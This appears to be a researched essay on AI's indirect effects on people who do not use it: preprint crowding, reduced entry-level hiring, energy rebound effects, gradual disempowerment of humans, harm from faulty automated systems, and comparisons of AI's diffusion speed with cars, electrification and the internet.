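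The cap on submissions also affects people who do not use AI, because it applies to everybody and counts rejected papers. Avasthi (2026) objects that it ties the pace of science to the number of hours volunteers can spare, when AI and automated laboratories are letting some people do research faster. The cap has not yet reduced the total number of submissions. ArXiv received about 42,000 papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This isn't very surprising, since a cap of two papers per person doesn't stop the total from rising as more people submit one each.

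It is harder to say how much of the growth is due to AI. Times Higher Education's *Eightfold increase in research papers ‘largely a positive sign’* (2026) describes a study that attributes most of the growth in scholarly publishing to investment in research, while acknowledging that the system is under strain. Investment may well explain arXiv's slow doubling up to 2024, but research budgets are unlikely to have doubled in the next two years. Some of the recent papers are presumably good ones that AI helped people finish sooner, but moderators still have to spend time on them.

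The comparison with roads fits less well for capacity. A city needs land and many years to add road space, but arXiv could perhaps use AI to do part of the checking. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools.

### Fewer first jobs

Entry-level jobs have long been the usual way into many professions. A new programmer or paralegal does routine work for fairly low pay and learns from more experienced colleagues. If AI can do the routine work, employers may hire fewer beginners, and even graduates who have never used AI may miss out on a job. Similarly, people without cars lost their grocer when it closed because most of its customers had started to drive.

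The main evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to track employment by age in occupations grouped by how much of the work AI could do. Among software developers aged 22 to 25, employment had fallen by nearly 20% from its late-2022 peak by July 2025, while older developers did much better. Across all the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% relative to the least exposed occupations. A revision in November 2025 raised that figure to 16%.

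A relative fall of 16% means that the number of young workers in the more exposed jobs ended up 16% lower than if it had kept pace with the number in less exposed work, not that 16% of them lost their jobs. The economists also made the comparison within firms, so they could remove the effect of a company doing badly, which would probably have led it to cut both kinds of job. They found the declines mainly in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than as an assistant, as one would expect if AI were responsible.

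In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Lichtinger and Hosseini (2025) reached a similar result using CVs and job adverts from about 285,000 American firms. After firms began recruiting people to integrate AI into their work, they employed fewer junior staff relative to other firms, but not fewer senior staff. Most of the fall came from slower hiring rather than dismissals. This fits the idea that a route into work can close without people noticing, because employers don't announce the jobs they decide not to advertise.

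Other studies have found very little effect on work. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records and found essentially no effect on pay or hours. Yale's Budget Lab looked at the whole American labour market in October 2025 and concluded that the mix of occupations wasn't changing unusually fast.

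These results conflict with the payroll study less than they seem to. People in their early twenties in exposed occupations make up a small part of the workforce, so their employment could fall sharply without much effect on a national average. The Danish study also mostly followed people who already had jobs, so graduates who were never hired would rarely appear in it.

The timing is a more serious problem, because American interest rates started rising in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Beginners tend to suffer first when hiring slows. Comparing jobs within the same firm only partly solves this, because expensive borrowing may lead a company to cancel software projects but keep its receptionists. The fall in young people's employment looks real, but AI's share of it is uncertain. Studies of 2023 to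 2025 also cannot rule out a larger effect since then, because AI systems have become far more capable.

If firms keep hiring fewer beginners, they may run short of experienced staff in ten years. Each firm has a reason not to worry, because it can hope to hire people other firms have trained. There can't be any evidence on this for a while yet.

### The cotton gin, the wider road and the cheaper prompt

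In 1793 Eli Whitney built the cotton gin, a machine that separated cotton fibre from its seeds far faster than people could by hand. Faster cleaning made cotton profitable across much of the American South, so planters grew far more of it and forced enslaved people to plant and pick it by hand. Census-takers counted about 700,000 enslaved people in the United States in 1790 and nearly 4 million in 1860. The forum post *“Cotton Gin” AI Risk* invites readers to imagine someone who cared about the treatment of enslaved people when the gin was invented. To that person, a machine that cleaned cotton for them would have seemed an obvious improvement.

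The gin wasn't the only cause. British mills wanted the cotton, and the enslaved population would have grown to some extent anyway, though planters and traders also moved about a million enslaved people to the new cotton lands. The post says Whitney was trying to reduce slave labour, but there is little evidence of this. In a letter to his father that year, he wrote about the fortune people expected him to make and predicted that the gin would put no class of people out of business.

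This is an extreme form of the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency makes an activity cheaper, people do more of it, and some or all of the saving disappears. The post applies this idea generally to AI. Someone who imagines AI doing a job people now do, and stops there, has left out how prices will change and how people will respond.

Roads are a milder example. Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, found that when an American metropolitan area had 10% more interstate highway, people drove about 10% more on it. Traffic therefore moved hardly any faster, and passengers on a bus in that traffic gained little.

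How much energy an efficiency gain saves depends on how strongly people respond to the lower price. Economists measure this by elasticity, roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Suppose energy is the whole cost of an AI answer, and engineers halve the energy each answer needs. If the elasticity is *e*, people will ask for 2ᵉ times as many answers, and total energy use will be 2ᵉ⁻¹ times what it was. With an elasticity of 0.5, energy use falls by 29% instead of 50%. With an elasticity of 1 it doesn't change, and with 1.5 it rises by 41%.

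Data centres are using more electricity even though AI has become more efficient. Google estimated in August 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, about a thirty-third of what it used a year earlier. Yet Google's data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023. The International Energy Agency expected the world's data centres to use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, more than twice the 415 they used in 2024.

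Numbers like these show efficiency and total use rising together, which does not prove a rebound, although people often present it as proof. Text requests are a small part of what Google's data centres do. AI also became much better over the same period, so people might have used it more even if each request had used as much energy as before. Measuring the rebound would require estimating how much people would use AI today if it had improved in quality but not in efficiency.

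Data centres were a counterexample between 2010 and 2018. *Recalibrating Global Data Center Energy-Use Estimates* (Masanet et al., 2020) found that their computing work rose by about 550% in that period, while their energy use rose by only 6%. Efficiency nearly kept up with demand then, but it has not since, perhaps because AI created demand faster than engineers could find savings.

People who don't use AI may still pay for some of it through their electricity bills. In the part of the eastern United States where PJM runs the grid, power companies pay in advance for enough generating capacity to meet peak demand. PJM's independent monitor estimated that data centres added about $9.3 billion to that cost for 2025–26. But researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group found in 2025 that American states with growing demand had generally seen smaller price rises over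 the previous five years, because the grid's fixed costs were spread over more sales. Both findings are plausible because, as with roads, new users help pay for a grid that has spare capacity, but once it is full, everyone has to pay to expand it.

### Institutions that no longer need people

In 1963 the committee overseeing the Buchanan Report expected governments to become preoccupied with car owners once most voters had cars. People without cars lost some influence, but they still worked, paid taxes and voted. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, consider what would happen if nearly everyone lost most of their influence in that way. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

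1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
2. AI will become a cheaper or better substitute for people in most of these roles.
3. Competition rewards whoever makes the substitution. A firm that keeps its staff out of loyalty loses business to one that doesn't, and countries face similar pressure.
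4. As institutions depend less on people, people lose the power that came from being able to strike, emigrate, refuse to fight or take their money elsewhere.
5. Each institution affects the others. Firms that grow rich from AI can lobby governments, for instance, and governments that live on taxes from those firms have less reason to listen to voters.
6. Eventually people can't regain control, and may be unable to secure even what they need to live.

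The argument holds even if every AI system does what the firm or ministry running it wants, though misalignment might make the problem worse.

Kulveit and colleagues point to states that depend on oil. A government with enough oil revenue doesn't need to tax its citizens much, so it may be less responsive to them. Political scientists disagree about how often this happens. Michael Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, found that oil does tend to make states less democratic, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), who followed countries over much longer periods, found no general effect. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government depends less on taxpayers. But Norway still needs its people to teach, nurse and drive buses, so it doesn't show what happens when a state needs hardly anyone's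 work.

Pensioners are probably the best evidence that people can be economically unnecessary and still have power. They do little paid work, but democracies treat them rather well because they vote. However, pensioners have the advantage that the workers who pay for their pensions expect to be old themselves. Votes also count only as long as officials, police and soldiers respect the result, and at present people do those jobs.

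Another reply is that people would still own property. If AI did all the work, shareholders would grow richer and could instruct their companies to look after human interests. But many people own very little, and an owner who insists on understanding each decision may lose out to one who lets the AI decide.

A more hopeful idea is that everyone could have a loyal AI adviser to read the small print, watch the government and bargain on their behalf. This would make a real difference to people who can't afford a lawyer now. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit complains that such answers often move the hard part of the problem elsewhere. For example, somebody has to make sure that the advisers are loyal and that poor people have good ones. If that is the government's job, the plan depends on the government still listening to its citizens.

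The car provides one example of a system that stopped needing some of its participants, in this case horses and mules. The United States had about 26 million of them around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Their owners had fed them because they were useful. Unlike horses, people can vote, own property and see what is coming. Whether they lose much power depends largely on how well those protections last without economic leverage. The argument identifies a plausible danger, but its middle steps are conjecture. The fall in hiring of young workers is at most weak evidence for the second step. A steady fall in the share of national income that goes to wages, or in the share of taxes that comes from wages, would be stronger evidence.

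### Harm from AI that works badly

Everything so far assumes that AI works. Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, thinks that people who worry about AI assume this too readily. In *Two Failure Modes of Emerging Technologies*, he distinguishes between technologies that work as intended but have unexpected results when many people use them, and technologies that don't work as well as their makers say. Apple's AirTags, which help people find their keys, belong to the first group because they also helped stalkers follow women. His extreme example of the second is Theranos, which sold blood tests that didn't work.

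In 2023 a public letter called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI. Karpf, writing shortly afterwards, supported a pause but thought the letter gave the wrong reason for it. He thought the bigger danger was that organisations would build AI into important services it was badly suited to. He also complained that warnings about AI's enormous power were good publicity for the companies selling it.

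His evidence about AI itself is out of date. He asked Google's chatbot at the time to summarise one of his books, and it attributed the book to a different author and made up the contents. Today's systems are much better, and his confidence that artificial general intelligence was not close now looks much less secure.

The rest of his argument doesn't depend on that forecast, because he also draws on older and simpler software. He cites Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* (2018), which describes what happened when American states automated their welfare services. In Indiana, applicants had not chosen the new system and couldn't avoid it, and it treated small mistakes in paperwork as a refusal to cooperate. The state rejected more than a million applications in three years, 54% more than in the three years before.

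When an automated welfare system makes a mistake, the applicant suffers, and the agency that bought the software may not notice for years. The system may even seem to be saving money. Comparing AI with the car tends to hide this sort of harm, because a driver whose car didn't start knew immediately, and superstores took trade from the high street because cars worked well. A faulty medical test is a better analogy, as is leaded petrol, which worked for the driver and harmed somebody else.

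The two kinds of failure need different remedies. A government worried that AI will do everything people do might slow its development or share out the gains. For AI that does some things badly, Karpf recommends published data, independent audits and penalties for failing to meet a standard. At a minimum, he thinks a new system should make fewer errors than whatever it replaces. That is a sensible test, but many agencies probably can't apply it because they don't know how many mistakes their staff were making.

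Both failures can happen together when an overview gives a poor answer and still keeps readers from visiting a website that had a good one. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) analysed 2.8 million search results from 2024 and 2025 and found that AI answers were less varied than ordinary results, and referred readers to fewer highly credible sources and more unreliable ones. Readers who rely on such answers may get worse information even if, like the participants in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, they notice no difference.

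### Which effects researchers have measured

For most of these mechanisms, researchers have measured an early step and not the later ones that would affect people who avoid AI.

| Mechanism | What the evidence covers | What is still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | People click on 38% fewer ordinary results when an overview appears | Readers who avoid AI will have less to read |
| Crowding | Submissions to arXiv doubled in two years, and its moderators report delays | How much of the growth is due to AI, and whether checking can keep up |
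| Fewer first jobs | Young Americans' employment fell in exposed occupations relative to others | That AI caused most of the fall, and that experienced staff will become scarce |
| Rebound | AI became more efficient while data centres used more electricity | That the efficiency caused the extra use |
| Dependence | Disputed evidence from oil states | Nearly all of the argument as it applies to AI |
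| AI that works badly | Case histories of failed welfare software | Whether current systems make fewer mistakes than the people they replace |

The early steps have at least become easier to study. The main British government study of how out-of-town stores affected market towns appeared 34 years after the first such store opened. Agarwal and Sen ran their experiment less than two years after Google gave overviews to all its American users, partly because it is easier to record in a browser when people don't click a link than to trace the customers a shop has lost. Browser data still can't show which articles publishers never commissioned or which jobs employers never advertised.

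## How fast AI is spreading compared with earlier technologies

Half of Britain's out-of-town shopping went up about a century after Karl Benz built his petrol car. Whether that makes the car a slow technology depends on which step is timed. Inventors first make something that works, as Benz did in his workshop. Firms then turn it into a product that ordinary people can afford, such as the cheap family car. People try it, as when a household buys its first car. They come to use it for more of what they do, as when the household drives more miles each year. Eventually they rearrange work, buildings and laws to suit it, as with the retail park. The last three steps make up diffusion, the spread of a technology through a population and into the way work and life are organised.

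A technology can spread quickly at one step and slowly at another. People who disagree about how fast AI is spreading are often measuring different steps. Most of the car's effects on people who didn't drive came with the last step.

### The S-shaped curve

Economists usually describe first use with a logistic curve, which looks like a stretched S. Zvi Griliches fitted one in 1957 to the spread of hybrid maize among farmers in the American Midwest. A few people start early, others follow once they have seen it work, and growth slows when the people left have the least reason to switch. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, give the formula, which in simpler symbols is:

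share of people using it in year *t* = *K* ÷ (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

*K* is the ceiling, *t*₀ is the year when use reaches half the ceiling, and *r* sets the speed. The ratio of users to future users multiplies by e^*r* each year. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling raises this ratio from 1:9 to 9:1, an 81-fold increase, which takes ln(81) ÷ *r*, or 4.39 ÷ *r*, years. That is 44 years if *r* is 0.1 a year and 11 years if *r* is 0.4.

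British car ownership was close to the slower of these. The share of households with a car rose from 14% in 1951 to 52% in 1971, and has since levelled off at about 75%. With 75% as the ceiling, *r* comes out at about 0.11, so the climb from a tenth of the ceiling to nine-tenths should take 38 years. (The fit is rough. The curve reaches 66% in the early 1980s, and households really got there in 1989.)

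The formula has two weaknesses that matter for AI. Early on, the curve is almost a plain exponential, so a technology that will stop at 20% of the population can look like one that will reach 90%. The formula also counts users without counting how much each one uses the technology. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, found that technologies no longer followed a logistic curve when the measure included depth of use as well.

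### Where to start the clock

Which technology looks fastest can depend on the starting date. The table shows times from both the date of an early working version and the date when many people could buy a product.

| Technology in the United States | Level of use | Years since an early version | Years since a widely sold product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | About one for every three households, 1920 | 35 (Benz's car, 1885) | 12 (Ford's Model T, 1908) |
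| Electric motors in factories | Just over half of power capacity, 1919 | 98 (Faraday's motor, 1821) | 34 (Sprague's motors, 1885) |
| Internet | About a fifth of people, 1997 | 28 (ARPANET, 1969) | 2 (end of limits on commercial traffic, 1995) |
| Generative AI | 45% of people aged 18 to 64, late 2024 | 66 (the perceptron, an early neural network, 1958) | 2 (ChatGPT, 2022) |

The rows count the years to different levels of use, so a difference of a few years doesn't mean much. But AI spread much more slowly than the car by the first count and much faster by the second. Counting from 2017, when Google researchers published the design behind today's chatbots, gives a middle answer of seven years.

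The best comparison, in the survey study that produced the 45% figure, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, counts from each technology's first mass-market product. On that basis, Americans adopted AI at work faster than the personal computer (PC), and adopted it overall faster than either the PC or the internet. The researchers copied the questions that a large government survey had asked about PCs from 1984 and about the internet from 2001, one of them told the Harvard Gazette (2024). This is a careful way to measure first use, though PCs were expensive in 1984 and chatbots are free to try.

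Comparing how quickly products gained users is cruder, but it gets more attention. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, years faster than Instagram or Netflix. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that a social network is of little use until other people join, and that Netflix charged a subscription and started with few films. ChatGPT's users in those two months were mostly people curious to try it, and Narayanan and Kapoor add that it apparently took another year to grow from 100 million users to 200 million.

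More than a billion people now use AI, four years after ChatGPT appeared. The internet took about ten years from 1995 to reach a billion users.

### Why electric factories took forty years

In 1990, Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, used the history of electricity to explain why computers had not yet made businesses visibly more productive. According to History News Network's summary of his argument, light bulbs were on sale by 1879 and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but an observer in 1900 would have seen little sign that electricity was making firms more efficient.

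Before electricity, one steam engine or water wheel drove a whole factory. It turned iron shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines (Devine, 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). The shafts and belts ran all day, even when few machines were in use. Machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts, and if a shaft broke, a whole room stopped work.

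Manufacturers first used electric motors to drive machinery in about 1883. For years most of them just replaced the steam engine with a motor, which turned the same shafts and belts. In textile mills a single motor might drive more than a thousand looms. Replacing the engine sometimes saved money, but it left the rest of the factory as it was. Later, engineers gave each group of machines its own motor and short shaft, and eventually each machine had its own motor.

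The larger gains came from that last change. Without overhead shafts, a factory could occupy one light, single-storey building, with the machines arranged in the order the work required. Managers could close one department for alterations while the others kept running. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that American manufacturing output, relative to the labour and capital used, grew by less than 1% a year for about thirty years, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

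The wait had several causes. Old factories still worked, and it didn't pay to knock them down. Electricity from the power companies became much cheaper only after about 1914 to 1917, when big regional stations took over from small local ones. The electric share of factory power then rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929, which implies an *r* of about 0.13. At that rate, going from 10% to 90% takes some 34 years. David and Wright also give a cause unrelated to electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended and industrial wages had risen by 50% to 70% relative to other prices, so employers had a strong reason to get more out of each worker.

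Rinehart (2026) brought this history into AI policy in June, telling the US Senate's banking committee that the change came after 1914–17, when regulations had loosened enough to allow experiments with new methods of production. David and Wright only partly support this account. They say that power companies largely escaped regulation by towns, but that the regional companies that cut their prices were regulated by the states. Moreover, these rules governed the companies that sold electricity, whereas the experiments took place in their customers' factories.

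A firm that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps the same forms, approvals and job descriptions may well be like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept the line shafts. The causes of delay are less alike. A factory owner had to wait until a building was worth replacing, whereas an office procedure is much cheaper to scrap. But procedures don't wear out as buildings do, so an organisation can keep a bad one indefinitely. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of American air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology.

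David's comparison of computers with electricity did fairly well as a forecast. American productivity boomed from 1995 to 2004, and Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, estimates that it grew only about half as fast in the 2010s. But David and Wright had warned in 1999 that, while the comparison could justify patience with computers, it couldn't show that a boom must come, or when. The timing of electrification itself varied between countries. British industry started later than American industry but had caught up in its use of electric power by the end of the 1930s, partly because it could copy methods that American firms had worked out slowly.

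### How long inventions take to reach other countries

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated how long countries took to adopt 15 technologies, using data on 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. A 2008 version of the study put the average at 47 years, with a median of 35 and a very wide spread. Railways and steamships took about a century to reach half the countries, while PCs and the internet took less than 15 years.

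Each adoption date was inferred from the shape of a country's growth in use, which tends to be steep soon after a technology arrives and flatter later. For example, the first American steamboat patent dates from 1788, and the growth of each country's merchant fleet implied that the United States adopted steam and motor ships in 1813 and Nigeria in 1959.

Later studies of more technologies produced similar averages. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) found an average of 42 years across 25 technologies, and Fink and colleagues found 41 years across 31.

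The lags have also shortened steadily. In the 2008 version, the lag was 4.3 years shorter on average for technologies invented ten years later, a trend that began long before computers. Fink and colleagues put the average lag at 50 years for technologies from before 1950 and 15 years for those from after 2000. Some of this fall probably comes from the cutoff in the data, because a technology invented in 1980 can't show a lag of more than 23 years in data that end in 2003. But Comin and Hobijn found that lags shortened at almost the same rate before 1950, where that problem is much smaller.

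A short lag before AI arrives would continue an old trend, so it wouldn't show that AI is unlike earlier technologies. The lag also doesn't measure how much people use a technology once it arrives. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced ones, and for older technologies the gap in use has widened even as the lags have shrunk.

### The argument that AI will take decades

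Narayanan and Kapoor rely heavily on this kind of history in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They treat AI as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that people use across most of the economy and that prompts further inventions, as electricity did. In their view, AI is a tool that people can keep under control, and its large effects will take decades.

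They divide the process into four stages. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, give a way to measure each one and something that slows it down:

| Stage | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of new methods | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into popular ideas |
| Innovation, or making products | Studies of how much a product helps its users | A model may be able to do a task but not reliably |
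| Adoption by individuals | Surveys | People need time to learn, and some uses are dangerous |
| Diffusion through organisations | Economic statistics | Firms, laws and customs have to change |

They start from the claim that AI does good or harm when people use it, not when researchers build it. AI can therefore improve very fast in the laboratory without changing society as quickly. For example, an AI that passes the bar exam has shown a capability, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions.

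The earlier stages also need information that only the later ones can supply. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* illustrates this by comparing AlphaZero with Waymo's self-driving cars. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Waymo's cars took about twenty years to develop because their developers had to test each improvement on real roads, where mistakes can kill people.

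Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour in areas where mistakes are serious, such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. They found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, had seemed accurate in the developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Experiences like that make institutions, and often regulators, cautious.

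*AI as Normal Technology* argues that surveys of AI use exaggerate its importance. In August 2024 about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The paper's figures imply that AI makes those hours 25% more productive, which would give a one-off rise in overall productivity of between 0.125% (0.25 × 0.5%) and 0.875% (0.25 × 3.5%). The paper even says it is possible that people took up AI much more slowly than PCs, since early PC owners paid a lot for their machines and may have used them for more hours. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, quotes this claim.

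According to their newsletter, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, on any given day almost a year after those models came out. Use jumped when OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically. This supports their view that a powerful model isn't necessarily a widely used one, but it also shows that a company can sometimes remove an obstacle to use overnight by changing a default.

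An advance in AI's abilities, however large, wouldn't count against this argument, as Narayanan and Kapoor say themselves. Fast reorganisation would.

### Newer figures for the same sum

The survey estimate used in their calculation has since risen. An earlier version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* put the share of working hours spent using generative AI at 1% to 5%, and the published version puts it at 1% to 7%. Assuming the same 25% gain, output would rise by 0.25% to 1.75%, twice the original estimate. Workers report saving time equal to 1.4% of all working hours, which falls within the new range. That figure is probably an upper limit on the extra output, since people don't necessarily use the time they save to do more work.

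The published version also reports that about 27% of workers had used AI for their job in the previous week, and only 10% used it every working day.

All of this describes late 2024, and AI has become far more capable since. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve analysis done mostly in June 2026, found that use was growing rapidly among both consumers and firms, but that most firms were still not using AI very intensively or at all.

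To produce a boom that adds one percentage point a year to productivity growth for ten years, AI would have to raise output per hour by about 10% in total. If AI made each assisted hour 25% more productive, it would have to assist about 40% of all working hours. That is far above 7%, but it doesn't look out of reach within ten years. If AI made each assisted hour twice as productive, assisting 10% of working hours would be enough.

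### No new roads, and nobody to ask

The fullest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that expects AI to start improving itself within 2 to 10 years. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that buys a sepsis tool needs meetings, contracts and training, but a doctor who wants a second opinion can type the treatment plan into a chatbot.

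The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors used AI to help with diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The questions differed, and the samples may have too, but the gap is wide enough to show that a single adoption figure is weak evidence of how widely doctors use AI. Neither figure measures how often the doctors consulted AI or whether they changed their minds as a result.

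The AI Futures Project also objects to counting hours of use, because people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, yet it has transformed shopping. This is a good objection. Families who drove to an out-of-town superstore once a week spent only an hour or two there, but that was enough to close local grocers. Hours of use indicate reasonably well how much work AI saves, but are a poor measure of how it affects everyone else.

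AI also avoids most of the constraints that slowed the car's spread. Fink and colleagues point out that motoring needed roads, petrol stations and repair shops as well as car factories. Somebody with a phone can start using a chatbot in a minute, and people may use AI without choosing to. The share of American searches that produced one of Google's AI Overviews nearly tripled in a year because Google added them to its results.

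Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. When they got the internet in the 1990s, prices, connection speeds and content improved gradually, so they learned as they went along. New AI features now reach everyone at once. They think this makes AI's spread feel dramatically faster but speeds it up only slightly, because people still need time to learn and organisations need longer to reorganise. They may be right about reorganisation, but the internet comparison suggests that immediate access speeds up first use more than slightly.

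The claim that AI needs no new infrastructure is wrong, though, if it includes the people who supply it. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that American data centres will require about $10.3 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2032. That would average 3.6% of GDP a year, a larger share than canals, railways, electrification, highways or telecommunications took in their own booms. The new data centres would use as much electricity as all American homes do now. (This is a projection, and it assumes that developers finish 183 gigawatts of capacity by 2032.)

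Data centres, unlike roads, can be far from the people who use them. Cars were of little use in a village until someone built a decent road there, but a data centre in Virginia can serve a user in Leeds over existing cables. A shortage of data centres would therefore make AI more expensive or slower for everyone and limit how much people used it, but it wouldn't stop newcomers from trying it.

Critics also argue that AI can help to install itself. Unlike a steam engine, an AI model can write the code that connects it to a company's records, draft new procedures and answer staff questions. The AI Futures Project compares using AI to consulting a paralegal, which takes no special equipment. But some customers still need people to help. OpenAI has sent engineers to work with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, to get its models to give useful advice on pesticides.

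### What had changed by late 2026

The best evidence for the critics comes from Anthropic, an AI company. In October 2026 Infobae reported, citing a securities filing by Anthropic, that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Daily code contributed per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level, and engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work instead of writing it line by line. Anthropic reorganised its work in this way in about two years, while factories needed decades for a similar change.

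Anthropic is about as well placed as any company to reorganise around AI. Its staff know the technology better than almost anyone, programmers can test code by running it, and no regulator has to approve each change. The company was founded in 2021, so it had few old procedures to replace, like a manufacturer who built a new factory in the 1920s. More code doesn't necessarily mean more useful software, and the figures don't show how much of the increase was worth having. Even so, they show that reorganisation doesn't always take decades, at least for software firms. These firms matter more than their size suggests because AI also helps with AI research.

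The rest of the economy looks much more like Narayanan and Kapoor's description. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, believes AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". He estimates that the data centre boom has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices. These increases come from spending on AI rather than from people using it to work more productively.

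That estimate is much lower than another, often-quoted figure of Furman's. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites his calculation that investment in data centres and related equipment accounted for roughly 90% of American growth in the first six months of 2025. Both figures can be right, because the smaller one takes account of imports. America buys most of the equipment abroad, and imports don't add to its GDP.

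Economists disagree about whether productivity has taken off. Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the payroll study of young workers, thinks it has. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports that he sees a doubling of productivity growth in 2025 as the start of a "harvest phase", when firms begin to benefit from reorganising. Firms look less productive at first because they are spending time and money on the reorganisation.

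Other evidence gives less reason to think AI has raised productivity. The Economist estimated that output per hour grew about 1.9% in 2025, slightly below the long-run average. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* gives a higher figure, about 2.5% over the year to early 2026. But it also cites a San Francisco Federal Reserve measure that counts capital as well as labour and removes the effect of working people and machines harder. On that measure, productivity grew by only 0.07%. Carollo and colleagues add that productivity had begun to pick up before generative AI was widespread, so AI probably isn't the main cause.

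National statistics may be too imprecise to show an effect of the expected size. Even the top of Narayanan and Kapoor's original range, spread over two years, would add only about 0.4 points a year, less than the gap between the two estimates of output per hour. RAND, an American research institute, explains that GDP also largely leaves out the value of free services such as chatbots. Executives may also be too optimistic. Fortune (2026) describes an Atlanta Fed survey of about 750 executives, who estimated larger gains from AI than researchers could find in measures such as revenue. The Atlanta Fed's explanation was that the output would come later. That is possible, but those measures would look the same for now if the gains were imaginary.

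None of this refutes the critics. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, cites average growth and unemployment below 5% as evidence that AI is behaving normally. But people who expect AI to transform the economy after it starts improving itself would also expect ordinary growth before then. Both sides would have predicted roughly the 2026 statistics, so the next few years should be more informative. If ordinary firms outside software reorganised as quickly as Anthropic has, that would count against the normal technology view.

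A boom could also fade. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, distinguish inventions such as the light bulb, which raise output per hour until everyone has them and then stop adding to growth, from those such as the dynamo, which add to growth for longer. Faster adoption of an invention like the light bulb would bring the gain sooner but would not make it bigger.

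### What the gap means for regulators

Suppose a regulator notices a problem when a technology has reached 10% of its eventual users, and takes ten years to collect evidence and pass a rule. If the growth rate *r* is 0.1, as it roughly was for British cars, 23% of eventual users will have adopted the technology by then, and the rest will start under the new rule. If *r* is 0.4, 86% will have adopted it. The regulator then has to change the habits of many more people who already depend on the product, even though it took the same time to act.

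How hard it is to give up a technology depends on what people have built around it. A billion people could stop using chatbots tomorrow with some annoyance, but it would be much harder for a town to give up cars. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations restructure around a technology long after they first use it, regulators get a period when AI is common enough to study but organisations don't yet depend on it heavily. For leaded petrol, the comparable period was before car makers had designed their engines around it.

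Some harms, however, appear before organisations restructure around AI. Websites lost visitors as soon as Google put answers above its links, and arXiv's submissions doubled in two years without universities changing how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor mention AI companions and delusions that chatbots encourage, which surprised most observers. Harms like these spread as quickly as people start using AI, so regulators need ways to act within months, such as temporary limits that expire unless renewed. ArXiv's cap on submissions is a small example.

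For the slower harms, regulators mainly need to know when institutions are becoming dependent on AI, and user counts don't measure this. It would be more useful to know what share of decisions staff in a hospital or benefits office now leave to AI, and whether they could still do the work if the system failed. Governments could start with their own offices, which already use AI. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. AI may also help regulators work faster, although an agency that adopts it hastily could repeat Indiana's mistakes with welfare applications.

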